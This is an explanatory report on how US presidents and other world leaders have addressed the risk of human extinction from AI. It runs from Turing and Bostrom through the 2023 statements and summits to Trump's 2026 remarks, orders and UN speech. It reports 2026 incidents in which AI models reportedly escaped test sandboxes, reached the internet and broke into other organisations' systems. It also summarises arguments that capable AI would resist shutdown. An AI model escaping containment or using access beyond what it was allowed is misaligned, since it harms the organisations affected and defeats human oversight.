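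Vance was more forthcoming three months later in an interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times. He said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years and, in one of its two endings, wipe out humanity. Douthat asked whether the government could call a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI.

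Vance's answer falls somewhere between vague and endorsing. He treated an AI out of control as something a government might have to face, which a lenient judge would count as endorsing the concern, but the only catastrophe he described himself was a Chinese victory. He is one of very few presidents or vice presidents known to have read a detailed account of how AI might destroy humanity, and he took from it, at least in part, a reason not to slow down.

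Trump said less about danger in his own speeches that year. Launching his AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, he compared AI to a newborn baby that had to be allowed to thrive, and said politics and foolish rules must not stop it. At the United Nations on 23 September, he proposed an AI system for checking that countries were not developing biological weapons. He said AI could be "one of the great things ever" but could "also be dangerous", according to The Signal's *Trump warns against globalist agendas in UN address, holds bilaterals*. In the same speech, he said the world "literally might come to an end" if the most powerful weapons were used. Like Biden in 2023, he spoke to the assembly about both AI and the end of humanity without connecting them.

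### What Trump's orders did with catastrophic risk

Trump revoked Biden's order, along with many others, on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. That ended the duty to report tests for self-replication and dangerous weapons. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which called for American dominance in AI and for systems free of ideological bias, and asked his advisers for an action plan. Catastrophic risk was not among the order's stated concerns.

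The AI Action Plan that followed in July contained more than 90 measures, mostly to speed up research, construction and exports. It also acknowledged that nobody understands the inner workings of the most advanced models well, and recommended research into control and interpretability (finding out why a model does what it does). It called for the government to test leading models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers. The plan justified these safety measures on grounds of national security and reliability, and did not mention extinction.

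In December 2025, Trump's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) directed officials to identify "onerous" state AI laws and, as far as the law allowed, to make states that had them ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. It also directed the government to challenge such laws in court and to propose a national framework that would override them but spare state laws on child safety, among other subjects. The order did not repeal any state law by itself. It gave no such protection to laws on catastrophic risk, such as the one California had passed in September, which requires the largest developers to publish how they handle dangers that include a model evading its developer's control. A president who thought extinction a serious possibility would presumably have protected those laws too.

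His position shifted somewhat in 2026, after Anthropic announced a model with exceptional hacking abilities. The Los Angeles Times reported that during Trump's visit to Beijing that spring, the administration signalled interest in negotiating AI guardrails with China. On 2 June he signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Participation was voluntary, and under its terms the order could not be read as authorising compulsory licences.

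The order's narrower scope matters more here than its voluntary design. Biden's definition had included weapons, hacking and the evasion of human control, while Trump's order selected models by their cyber capabilities alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described this as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making systems act on human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. It also noted that the voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to join. Three days after the order, Trump issued a separate memorandum that brought back control as a specification for government purchases, requiring that AI systems adopted for national security be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

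### The statements compared

| Date | Speaker and setting | Danger raised | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2016 | Obama, Wired interview | Machines taking over the world | Dismissive, mildly |
| May 2023 | Biden, meeting with company heads | "Enormous danger", unspecified | Vague |
| June 2023 | Biden, Air Force Academy | AI overtaking human thinking | Vague, near loss of control |
| Sept 2023 | Biden, United Nations | Technology that governs people | Vague |
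| Oct 2023 | Biden, signing his order | Weapons, hacking, fakes | Vague |
| Nov 2023 | Harris, London speech | Threats to humanity's existence | Endorsing |
| Feb 2024 | Trump, Fox Business interview | Faked videos | Vague |
| Sept 2024 | Biden, United Nations | Fakes, pathogens, bioweapons | Vague |
| Jan 2025 | Biden, farewell address | Risks for humanity; threats to rights and security | Vague |
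| Feb 2025 | Vance, Paris speech | None identified | Silent |
| May 2025 | Vance, New York Times interview | AI out of control; Chinese AI | Between vague and endorsing |
| July 2025 | Trump, AI Action Plan speech | None | Silent |
| Sept 2025 | Trump, United Nations | AI may "be dangerous" | Vague |

### Are interviews franker than speeches?

Obama and Vance made two of the more explicit statements in interviews, but politicians have not always spoken more freely about extinction there than in speeches. Harris went further than either of them in a formal speech, while Trump expressed plenty of alarm in his 2024 interviews but did not mention extinction.

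A better explanation is that somebody else had raised the subject. Dadich asked Obama about Bostrom, Douthat asked Vance about AI getting out of control, and Harris was in London for a summit about AI safety, where existential threats were already under discussion. Biden's remark to the Air Force graduates fits less well, because nobody had asked him, though he was repeating what worried scientists had told him. A president giving the State of the Union address faces no interviewer and chooses the subjects. If this explanation is right, what presidents say in the most candid settings is a poor guide to what they will tell Congress. But it rests on a handful of cases, and a single address by a president with strong views on the subject could disprove it.

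The contrast between documents and speeches is better supported, because it appears under both presidents. Biden's order dealt with AI that deceives its overseers, but his signing remarks didn't mention it. Trump's Action Plan recommended research on controlling AI, but at its launch he instead compared AI to a baby. Officials can address a danger in policy without the president describing it to the public, so a new order or memorandum on loss of control would be only modest evidence that the next address will mention it.

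The phrase "artificial intelligence" came up only 19 times in White House press briefings in 2024, or about once every 19 days, even though agencies were carrying out Biden's order that year and he was preparing his memorandum. Forecasters on the question by odelaney and PeterWildeford had expected 20.5 uses. The count understates how often the subject came up because it leaves out the abbreviation "AI", which Biden used in that year's address. It also includes uses of the phrase on any topic, from jobs to faked voices, so discussion of extinction made up at most part of the total.

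## How did the fear of AI extinction reach world leaders?

The argument that AI could cause human extinction was more than seventy years old when scientists and company heads brought it to heads of government over a few weeks in the spring of 2023. By the end of October, two leaders outside the United States had raised it in major speeches.

### From Turing to Bostrom

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, told a British audience in 1951 that once machines could think, people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park, described how this could happen. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at all such tasks could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good concluded that the first "ultraintelligent machine"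 would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Few researchers worked on that proviso until 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. In 2014, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* explained to a wide readership why docility might be hard to achieve. He argued that a very capable system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk also issued warnings that year, and the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the open letters of March 2023 and October 2025.

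British officials noticed the fear early. The UK's 2021 national AI strategy said the government took seriously the long-term risk of a general AI whose aims did not match people's. But many specialists disliked the subject. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a study that used interviews from 2022, an arts and humanities scholar said that Bostrom and Tegmark's "wonderful stories" made superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this didn't make it the greatest risk.

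### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* appeared on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation, but it did not use the word "extinction". It eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but no major laboratory stopped training.

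Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. He wrote in *Time* that the most likely result of building superhuman AI was that everyone on Earth would die. When a reporter asked Biden's press secretary about this at a briefing the next day, people in the room laughed.

The Future of Life Institute credited its own open letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). ChatGPT, released less than four months before the letter, would probably have started some such conversation anyway, but the letter did get the idea of losing control of AI into general news coverage. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google so that he could speak more freely. He told a conference that AI might "keep us around for a while to keep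 the power stations running", but perhaps not after that, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published the 22-word sentence that politicians ended up quoting and that von der Leyen would read out that September. It placed the danger alongside other risks to whole societies, "such as pandemics and nuclear war". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed too, as did professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia, Kersti Kaljulaid. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. It noted that they did not include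 Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. No other leader from Meta signed either.

In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers said they wanted to move the subject further into "the overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss in public without seeming extreme. The one-sentence statement suited that aim better than the pause letter had. It did not explain how AI might kill everyone, when, or what anyone should do about it, so people who disagreed on all three could sign it. A politician who endorsed the pause letter had to support a pause in AI development, but any politician could quote the extinction statement and then announce whatever policy they already had.

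### London and the United Nations respond

Rishi Sunak heard the warning six days before its publication, when he met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street on 24 May. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* called this the first time the prime minister had publicly acknowledged such a threat. Altman and Amodei had both been at the White House twenty days earlier, when Biden spoke of "enormous danger", but the official American account of that meeting did not mention existential threats.

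Sunak shared the extinction statement online within about a day of its release and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He told broadcasters that he wanted people to be reassured. He was less comfortable giving his own opinion. On 7 June he said he wanted to avoid "scaremongering", according to LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023). At London Tech Week the following week, he was asked directly whether there was an existential risk. The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* reports that he began with jobs and misuse before mentioning "very significant risks that some would call existential". That month he also put Ian Hogarth in charge of the government's new AI taskforce. Hogarth, an investor, had published a Financial Times essay in April calling for a slowdown in the race towards "God-like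 AI".

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, discussed the statement about two weeks after it appeared, at a press briefing on lies and hatred online. He said that scientists had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and that "we must take those warnings seriously" (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). He feared that AI could abolish human agency and become "a monster that nobody will be able to control". He liked the idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but pointed out that only governments could create one. He also insisted that future catastrophes must not distract from the damage digital technology was already doing. Company heads had reached him too, and Altman had recently attended a meeting of the UN's senior managers. On 18 July Britain convened the Security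 Council's first debate on AI, where Guterres said that he had been "shocked and impressed" by the newest systems (Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*).

### Two speeches in the autumn of 2023

Ursula von der Leyen's address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023 is the closest foreign parallel to a State of the Union address that mentions AI extinction. It also covered a wide range of topics, from inflation to Ukraine. In *2023 State of the Union Address*, von der Leyen (2023) raised AI in a section on making life easier for business, just after promising to cut companies' reporting obligations by a quarter. She read out the extinction statement and turned immediately to policy, organised under guardrails, governance and guiding innovation. She wanted Parliament and the member states to adopt the AI Act quickly, and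 she offered AI start-ups time on Europe's supercomputers.

The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, long before the extinction statement, and designed it mainly around particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Von der Leyen therefore used a warning about extinction to speed up a law written mostly to address other harms. The warning was one sentence long, and she never returned to it.

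On 26 October, Sunak (2023) gave a speech entirely about AI, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, to the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. He said the "easy speech" would have been about opportunities, but the right one had to address people's fears. He began with chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and crime. Then he said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could "lose control of AI completely" through what some people call superintelligence. He read out the extinction statement, and added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen.

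Sunak said he was acting anyway because the consequences would be extremely serious, however unlikely, and because many of the biggest developers were themselves issuing the warning. He announced an AI Safety Institute to examine new models, because companies should not be "marking their own homework", and a global panel of experts to report on the science. But he refused to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The rest of the speech covered benefits, from nuclear fusion to dementia treatments, but the press focused on the extinction warning. In the Spectator article *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, Heale (2023) suggested that "Dr Doom" would be an apt nickname for him.

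The first AI Safety Summit opened six days later at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) recalled Turing and the breaking of the Enigma cipher. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and mentioned problems of control. The declaration did not mention extinction, possibly because 28 governments had to agree on the text. Pope Francis came closer in December, when he warned that some uses of AI "may pose a risk to our survival", according to a Reuters report that Manifold quotes.

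### Why could they say it when presidents did not?

None of these leaders has explained why they raised the danger, so their reasons have to be inferred from their positions. Each had a proposal that the danger helped to justify. Von der Leyen needed votes for a law, Sunak had a summit to host, and Guterres wanted an international agency. But Biden also had a policy to promote, the executive order he announced four days after Sunak's speech, and he said nothing about AI escaping human control.

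A more promising explanation is that warning of extinction creates a harder political problem for a US president than for other leaders. A leader who says that a technology could kill everyone can expect to be asked why they allow companies to build it. Sunak could answer with a summit and a testing institute, because all the leading laboratories except Google DeepMind were outside his country. The strictest European rules would apply mostly to American companies. Guterres has no industry to protect and no voters, and his office exists to deal with problems that no country can solve alone. A US president governs the country where most of the leading developers are based. He could try to stop them, and would have to defend his decision either way, with China as the obvious rival.

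If this is right, China's leader should be as reluctant as America's. Manifold's market on famous people offers weak support. It had already resolved "yes" for Vladimir Putin, whose country has no leading AI company, when traders still gave Xi Jinping a 20% chance. But Harris, an American official with the same companies to think about, did say it in London.

The audience probably mattered too. Sunak was speaking to scientists about AI alone, and had time for several paragraphs of qualification. Von der Leyen did not, but European voters do not elect the Commission president directly and few of them watch her speech. Both leaders read out the experts' sentence instead of giving their own estimate. A US president could do the same in the State of the Union in about ten seconds.

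### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

By the end of 2023, the White House and Downing Street had discussed the risk of human extinction from AI, as *Big bang, low bar* observes, and critics thought the issue was getting too much attention. In an editorial that June, the journal *Nature* wrote that AI posed risks today and that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". On this view, concern about hypothetical machines takes ministers' time away from biased software, faked images and lost jobs. Many critics add that the warnings suit AI companies, because an executive who warns about a godlike future product advertises its power and gets invited to help write the rules.

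The charge about access had some merit. The heads of three companies met Sunak before the extinction statement became public, Hassabis was a government adviser, and Sunak cited the developers' own fears as a reason to act. Sunak then declined to regulate them. But Meta had the same commercial interest in hype as its rivals, and its leaders did not sign the statement, while Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak out.

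*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The argument requires that such talk causes the effects critics blame on it, such as hype, investment and the prominence of technology executives, and that these effects draw attention away from present harms. The paper questions both steps. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and may also have prompted the fears. Companies also worry publicly about immediate harms, because these damage their brands. The paper concedes one point that seems important, which is that executives who resist regulation and ask to regulate themselves really could distract from current harms. But this is an objection to lobbying, and it applies whichever danger the lobbyists talk about.

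Critics from poorer countries instead ask whose future counts. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that existential risk should not be played down entirely but questions why wealthy people in the global North should rank it first. Its example of a neglected harm is the misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's chatbots. It also reports that a House of Lords committee thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and warned policymakers not to be distracted by them, although the committee did not rule out catastrophe. The committee published that view in February 2024, three months after Sunak's summit.

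Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the idea on members of the public in three online experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The 10,800 participants were mostly in the United States, with some in Britain. One group read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated to what extent AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter.

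The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the first experiment, concern about AI's capacity for immediate harm rose slightly. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop.

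This is decent evidence that readers can worry about two things at once, but it reveals little about ministers, budgets or speeches, where time and money are fixed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the experiment as evidence against the simple claim that extinction talk distracts individuals, but leaves open whether such talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms harder to see. Nobody seems to have measured that effect with a method as clean as a randomised experiment.

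### From safety to action and security

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, was the high point of the Bletchley approach. Sixteen companies, including Chinese and Emirati ones, promised to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing a model if they could not make it safe enough. Ten countries and the EU agreed to link their safety institutes in a network.

France hosted the next meeting, the AI Action Summit, in February 2025. Less than two weeks earlier, the expert panel that Sunak had promised, chaired by Bengio, had published its *International AI Safety Report*, which included a section on loss of control. The report had little effect on the summit. President Emmanuel Macron promoted €109 billion of investment in France, von der Leyen said that the race for AI was far from over, and Vance played down safety. About sixty countries signed a statement on inclusive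 and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, and Britain complained that the text did not do enough on the harder questions of national security. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

Since Bletchley, Sunak had lost the July 2024 election, Trump had returned to office, and Europe had grown more worried about falling behind. Von der Leyen had helped prompt that worry in her 2023 speech, when she asked the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi to write a report on European competitiveness. His report, delivered a year later, partly blamed burdensome regulation for Europe's weakness in technology. In the week of the Paris summit, the Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI.

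Governments also changed their vocabulary. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States removed "safety" from its institute's name. India called the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit. The British institute continued its work on catastrophic risk under the new name. It kept testing models for dangerous abilities, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

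When ministers announced the British institute's new name, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is evidence against the distraction argument, which predicts that present harms should get more attention when leaders stop talking about extinction. In 2025 both subjects got less attention, probably because governments had become more interested in economic growth. Child safety and faked images did better, but they had powerful supporters of their own.

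The UN was the main exception to the change of tone. In January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, Guterres told business and political leaders at Davos that the world faced two existential dangers, climate change and unregulated AI (Global Issues' *At Davos, Guterres slams backsliding on climate commitments* (2025)). The Security Council held an open debate on AI that September. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* records speakers warning that misuse or weaponisation could threaten humanity's existence, though they were more concerned about people using AI as a weapon than about AI escaping human control.

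### The return, without the company heads

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the same month, and it became a New York Times bestseller. They argue that engineers do not write a modern AI system's goals. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour looks right, and cannot tell what goals it will pursue once it is much more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would almost certainly pursue something that does not require living humans, and that people would lose the resulting conflict. They call for an enforced international ban, including control of the most powerful computer chips. Critics object that they treat one possible outcome of training as nearly certain, and that real systems have so far become more obedient as they have become more useful. The book matters here because politicians could repeat its title without having read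 it.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* gives human extinction as one of the reasons. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, among the supporters. The institute was delighted to have both Bannon and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

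The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement but not the 2025 one. This weakens the claim that extinction talk serves the companies, because banning a product does not help them sell it. The 2025 statement was also less useful to heads of government, because the prohibition it proposed would fall hardest on American firms, while the 2023 statement was compatible with any policy. No leader of a major power adopted the 2025 statement as von der Leyen and Sunak had adopted the earlier one.

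The scientists made more progress through official channels. At Guterres's urging, the UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI in 2025, much like the body von der Leyen had proposed two years before. The United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) introduces Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as leaders of the forty-member panel. Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, was now writing evidence for 193 governments. According to *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a timeline from the UN's information office in Brussels (UNRIC), the panel warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". The phrase "on its own" matters because most official texts blame only the users.

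Guterres drew on the panel's first report when he opened a global meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July. He said that institutions built for machines that follow commands were not ready for "machines that decide", and that this might be the last generation able to set the terms on which humans and machines coexist (Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Most of the speech was about children, truth, electricity and the gap between rich and poor countries. He recalled that when he raised AI at the General Assembly in 2017, only two other leaders mentioned it.

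He was more explicit on 16 September 2026, when he named "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026) reports that he spent nearly half his remarks on AI and said that pauses by only a few countries would not work. Including inequality shows that he uses "existential" loosely, but his fear of a "gigantic disaster at global level", in Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*, is close to the researchers' meaning. By then company heads were again issuing warnings. Guterres was responding to Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown, and Altman and Musk had also said that development needed to slow, though Mark Zuckerberg of Meta kept his distance, as his company had in 2023.

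Six days later, Guterres gave his last address to the General Assembly as secretary-general. He compared AI with nuclear weapons in the Cold War, when rivals built channels to prevent catastrophe, and called for "responsible pacing" of its development, according to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*. Trump addressed the assembly the same day and rejected international efforts to control AI, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026).

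## What did President Trump do when the question reached him in 2026?

On 10 September 2026 a reporter asked Donald Trump whether he worried that AI could lead to human extinction, and he said he did not. Over the next two weeks he called the idea a hoax and then ridiculed it in front of the United Nations General Assembly. By the end of the month he had also signed a document in which six companies promised to control and audit their most powerful AI models.

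### Escaped agents, a pause and a resignation

The reporter's question followed weeks of bad news about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026) says OpenAI's developers reported that models had broken out of supposedly secure test spaces, reached the internet and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a site where programmers store code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions an incident at Meta and four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission.

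Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. No major laboratory had paused training when the open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause. In the break-ins, models left the environments their developers had built to contain them, which is an early step in most accounts of how people might lose control of AI. These were hacking incidents, and they did not show that an AI system could or would kill people.

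Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September, publicly connected AI to extinction. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic in the previous three years. *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (Mason, 2026) quotes his post on X accusing the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". "Self-improving" refers to AI systems designing better AI systems, a process I. J. Good described in 1965. Coxon expected the resulting systems to be able to "hack anything" and to acquire real power and resources. He also said that the teams building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

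Coxon knew what he had heard at work, but his claim about the teams is hard to check. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, said he agreed and put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade. His estimate covers a longer period than Coxon's, and one colleague's number does not establish what whole teams think. Still, it is unusual for an employee to say publicly that the industry's product has a one in ten chance of killing everybody. The same week, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work and hoped others would do the same, according to people who spoke to Mason anonymously.

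### From "no" to "hoax"

Trump was leaving Dallas when a reporter asked whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He was concerned about what would happen if the United States failed to "win AI". He estimated that the country was about a year ahead of China, which he considered a lot.

Like Trump, JD Vance turned to China when Ross Douthat asked him about runaway AI in 2025, but Vance admitted that he was unsure about a pause. Trump expressed no such uncertainty. He also hadn't raised the subject himself, since the reporter was the one who used the word "extinction".

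Four days later, on Monday 14 September, Trump raised the question himself in six posts about AI on Truth Social. On the Saturday, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called on AI companies to slow development, and Altman and Elon Musk had backed him. Share prices fell as the alarm spread. In one post Trump called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax, and in another he described robots "marching into our Cities, and getting rid of us all", according to Gulf News' *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He compared the fear to the investigation into his 2016 campaign's links with Russia and to his first impeachment, over Ukraine.

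Trump also wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and of "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". He said Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". According to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*, he said Democrats were promoting the fears and that the complaints about data centres belonged to the same campaign. He asked why AI companies wanted regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He also urged Google to reconsider a $15 billion AI investment in Finland, which he blamed on the difficulty of getting permits in the United States.

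He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that his administration had already stopped AI people, including Amodei, from doing bad or potentially bad things. These claims are hard to reconcile with the word "hoax", because taking credit for restraining AI companies implies that he saw some danger in what they were doing, even if it was far short of extinction.

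Obama and Biden could leave the question of extinction to researchers without anyone influential complaining. But in September 2026, the heads of the companies Trump was counting on for growth were asking to slow down, and investors were listening. Earlier presidents had mostly addressed the subject when someone else raised it, and Trump fits that pattern. He wasn't being interviewed on 14 September, but Amodei had in effect put the question to him in public two days before.

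On Saturday 19 September, Trump announced an "AI Force", modelled on the Space Force he created in his first term, and a "Czar" to lead it ("Only High I.Q. individuals need apply!"). Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump rechristens artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', dismisses AI risk concerns* notes that he gave no timetable and didn't say which department would house the force, only that it would work within the "existing Criminal and Civil Justice System". Its name changed to the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. A force within the justice system, as Trump first described it, would be better suited to pursuing people who misuse AI than to judging whether a new model is safe to build.

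The change of initials came from an online poll. On Saturday, Trump told his followers that people found "artificial intelligence" inaccurate and "ineloquent", and asked them to choose a replacement. On Sunday he dropped "Supreme Intelligence", which was losing badly. He thought this was because of its association with the Supreme Court. That left "Superior" and "Extreme", but by Monday he had moved on to "Super".

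### The post and the speech compared

Trump's post of Monday 21 September and his speech to the General Assembly the next day share so much wording that they probably came from one draft. No single news report carries the whole AI passage of the speech. The Western Journal's *Trump Attempts to Officially Give AI a New 'Much More Accurate' Name* (2026) transcribes the middle, and RedState's *Trump* (2026) transcribes the beginning and the end. The table sets those transcriptions beside the post as Raw Story published it.

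| Subject | Post, 21 September | UN speech, 22 September |
|---|---|---|
| Climate warnings | The same people said "We'll all be dead in twelve years" | Nearly word for word the same |
| Death by AI | "AI is going to kill us" | "AI is going to kill us all" |
| Robots | "robots are going to attack us" | The same |
| Hoax | "more of a Hoax" than Russia, Ukraine and climate change | In neither transcription |
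| Caution | "We will be careful" | "we have to be careful"; new technology "brings challenges" |
| China | The US is leading | The US is leading "by a lot" |
| Growth | Will not "stifle" it | The same |
| Law enforcement | Will "rein things in if we have to" | The same, and "we've already used it" |
| International control | Not mentioned | Rejects "a globalist scheme" |

Trump kept the line about AI killing people in the formal speech. RedState's highlights omit it, skipping from the new name to the race with China, but The Western Journal includes it, as does the Associated Press report in Boston 25 News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. Trump said "kill us all" where the written version has "kill us", which makes it slightly clearer that he meant everyone.

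Trump seems to have dropped the word "hoax" at the UN. Hindustan Times reported that he repeated it there, but quotes no sentence containing it, and it isn't in the passages that The Western Journal and RedState transcribe. If he did drop it, he softened the insult but still raised the subject. He also made a small concession, saying that super intelligence was "no exception" to the rule that major new technologies bring challenges.

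Some of the additions sound improvised. Trump wondered aloud whether the world would adopt his new name ("Let's see if I have any power"). He contradicted himself on law enforcement within seconds, promising that officials would rein things in if necessary and then that the government would "encourage it, not rein it in". He said the Justice Department had already acted "very powerfully" on the subject and that everything had worked out, but he did not identify the case.

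AI also took up much more of this speech than of his last address to Congress, in February. The AI passages in the two transcriptions total roughly 400 words, or nearly 8% of the 5,230 words Roll Call counts in the whole speech. In the February address, which was twice as long, AI's share was about 2%.

### What this suggests about an address to Congress

The UN speech is a good guide to the State of the Union in some respects. Both are formal, televised speeches that cover many subjects, and in both Trump works from a prepared text but departs from it. In September 2026, he raised the idea of AI killing everyone in a post on Monday and read out a fuller version to the world's governments on Tuesday. This greatly weakens the argument that speechwriters would keep the idea out of formal addresses and leave it for interviews and social media.

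The setting made it easier, though. António Guterres had called for safeguards against AI less than an hour earlier, and the Security Council was to discuss AI the next day. The UN's scientific panel had just warned of a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm. The leaders of more than 20 countries had signed a call for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but the United States and China had not, according to TV3's Lithuanian report *Donaldas Trumpas sugalvojo naują pavadinimą dirbtiniam intelektui*. Trump wanted to refuse all this, and ridiculing the danger was a way to explain why.

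Trump will have no secretary-general to answer in the House chamber. He will be speaking to voters who worry about data centres, and even dismissing the risk of extinction would remind them of it. But he likes to present himself as someone who exposes hoaxes, and members of Congress who want AI laws will be sitting in front of him. If he repeats the UN passage, the mention will be dismissive, and whether it counts depends on the rules discussed at the start.

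### A new name for AI

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the order directs the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows and calls for a proposed federal definition within 60 days. That deadline passed on 28 November.

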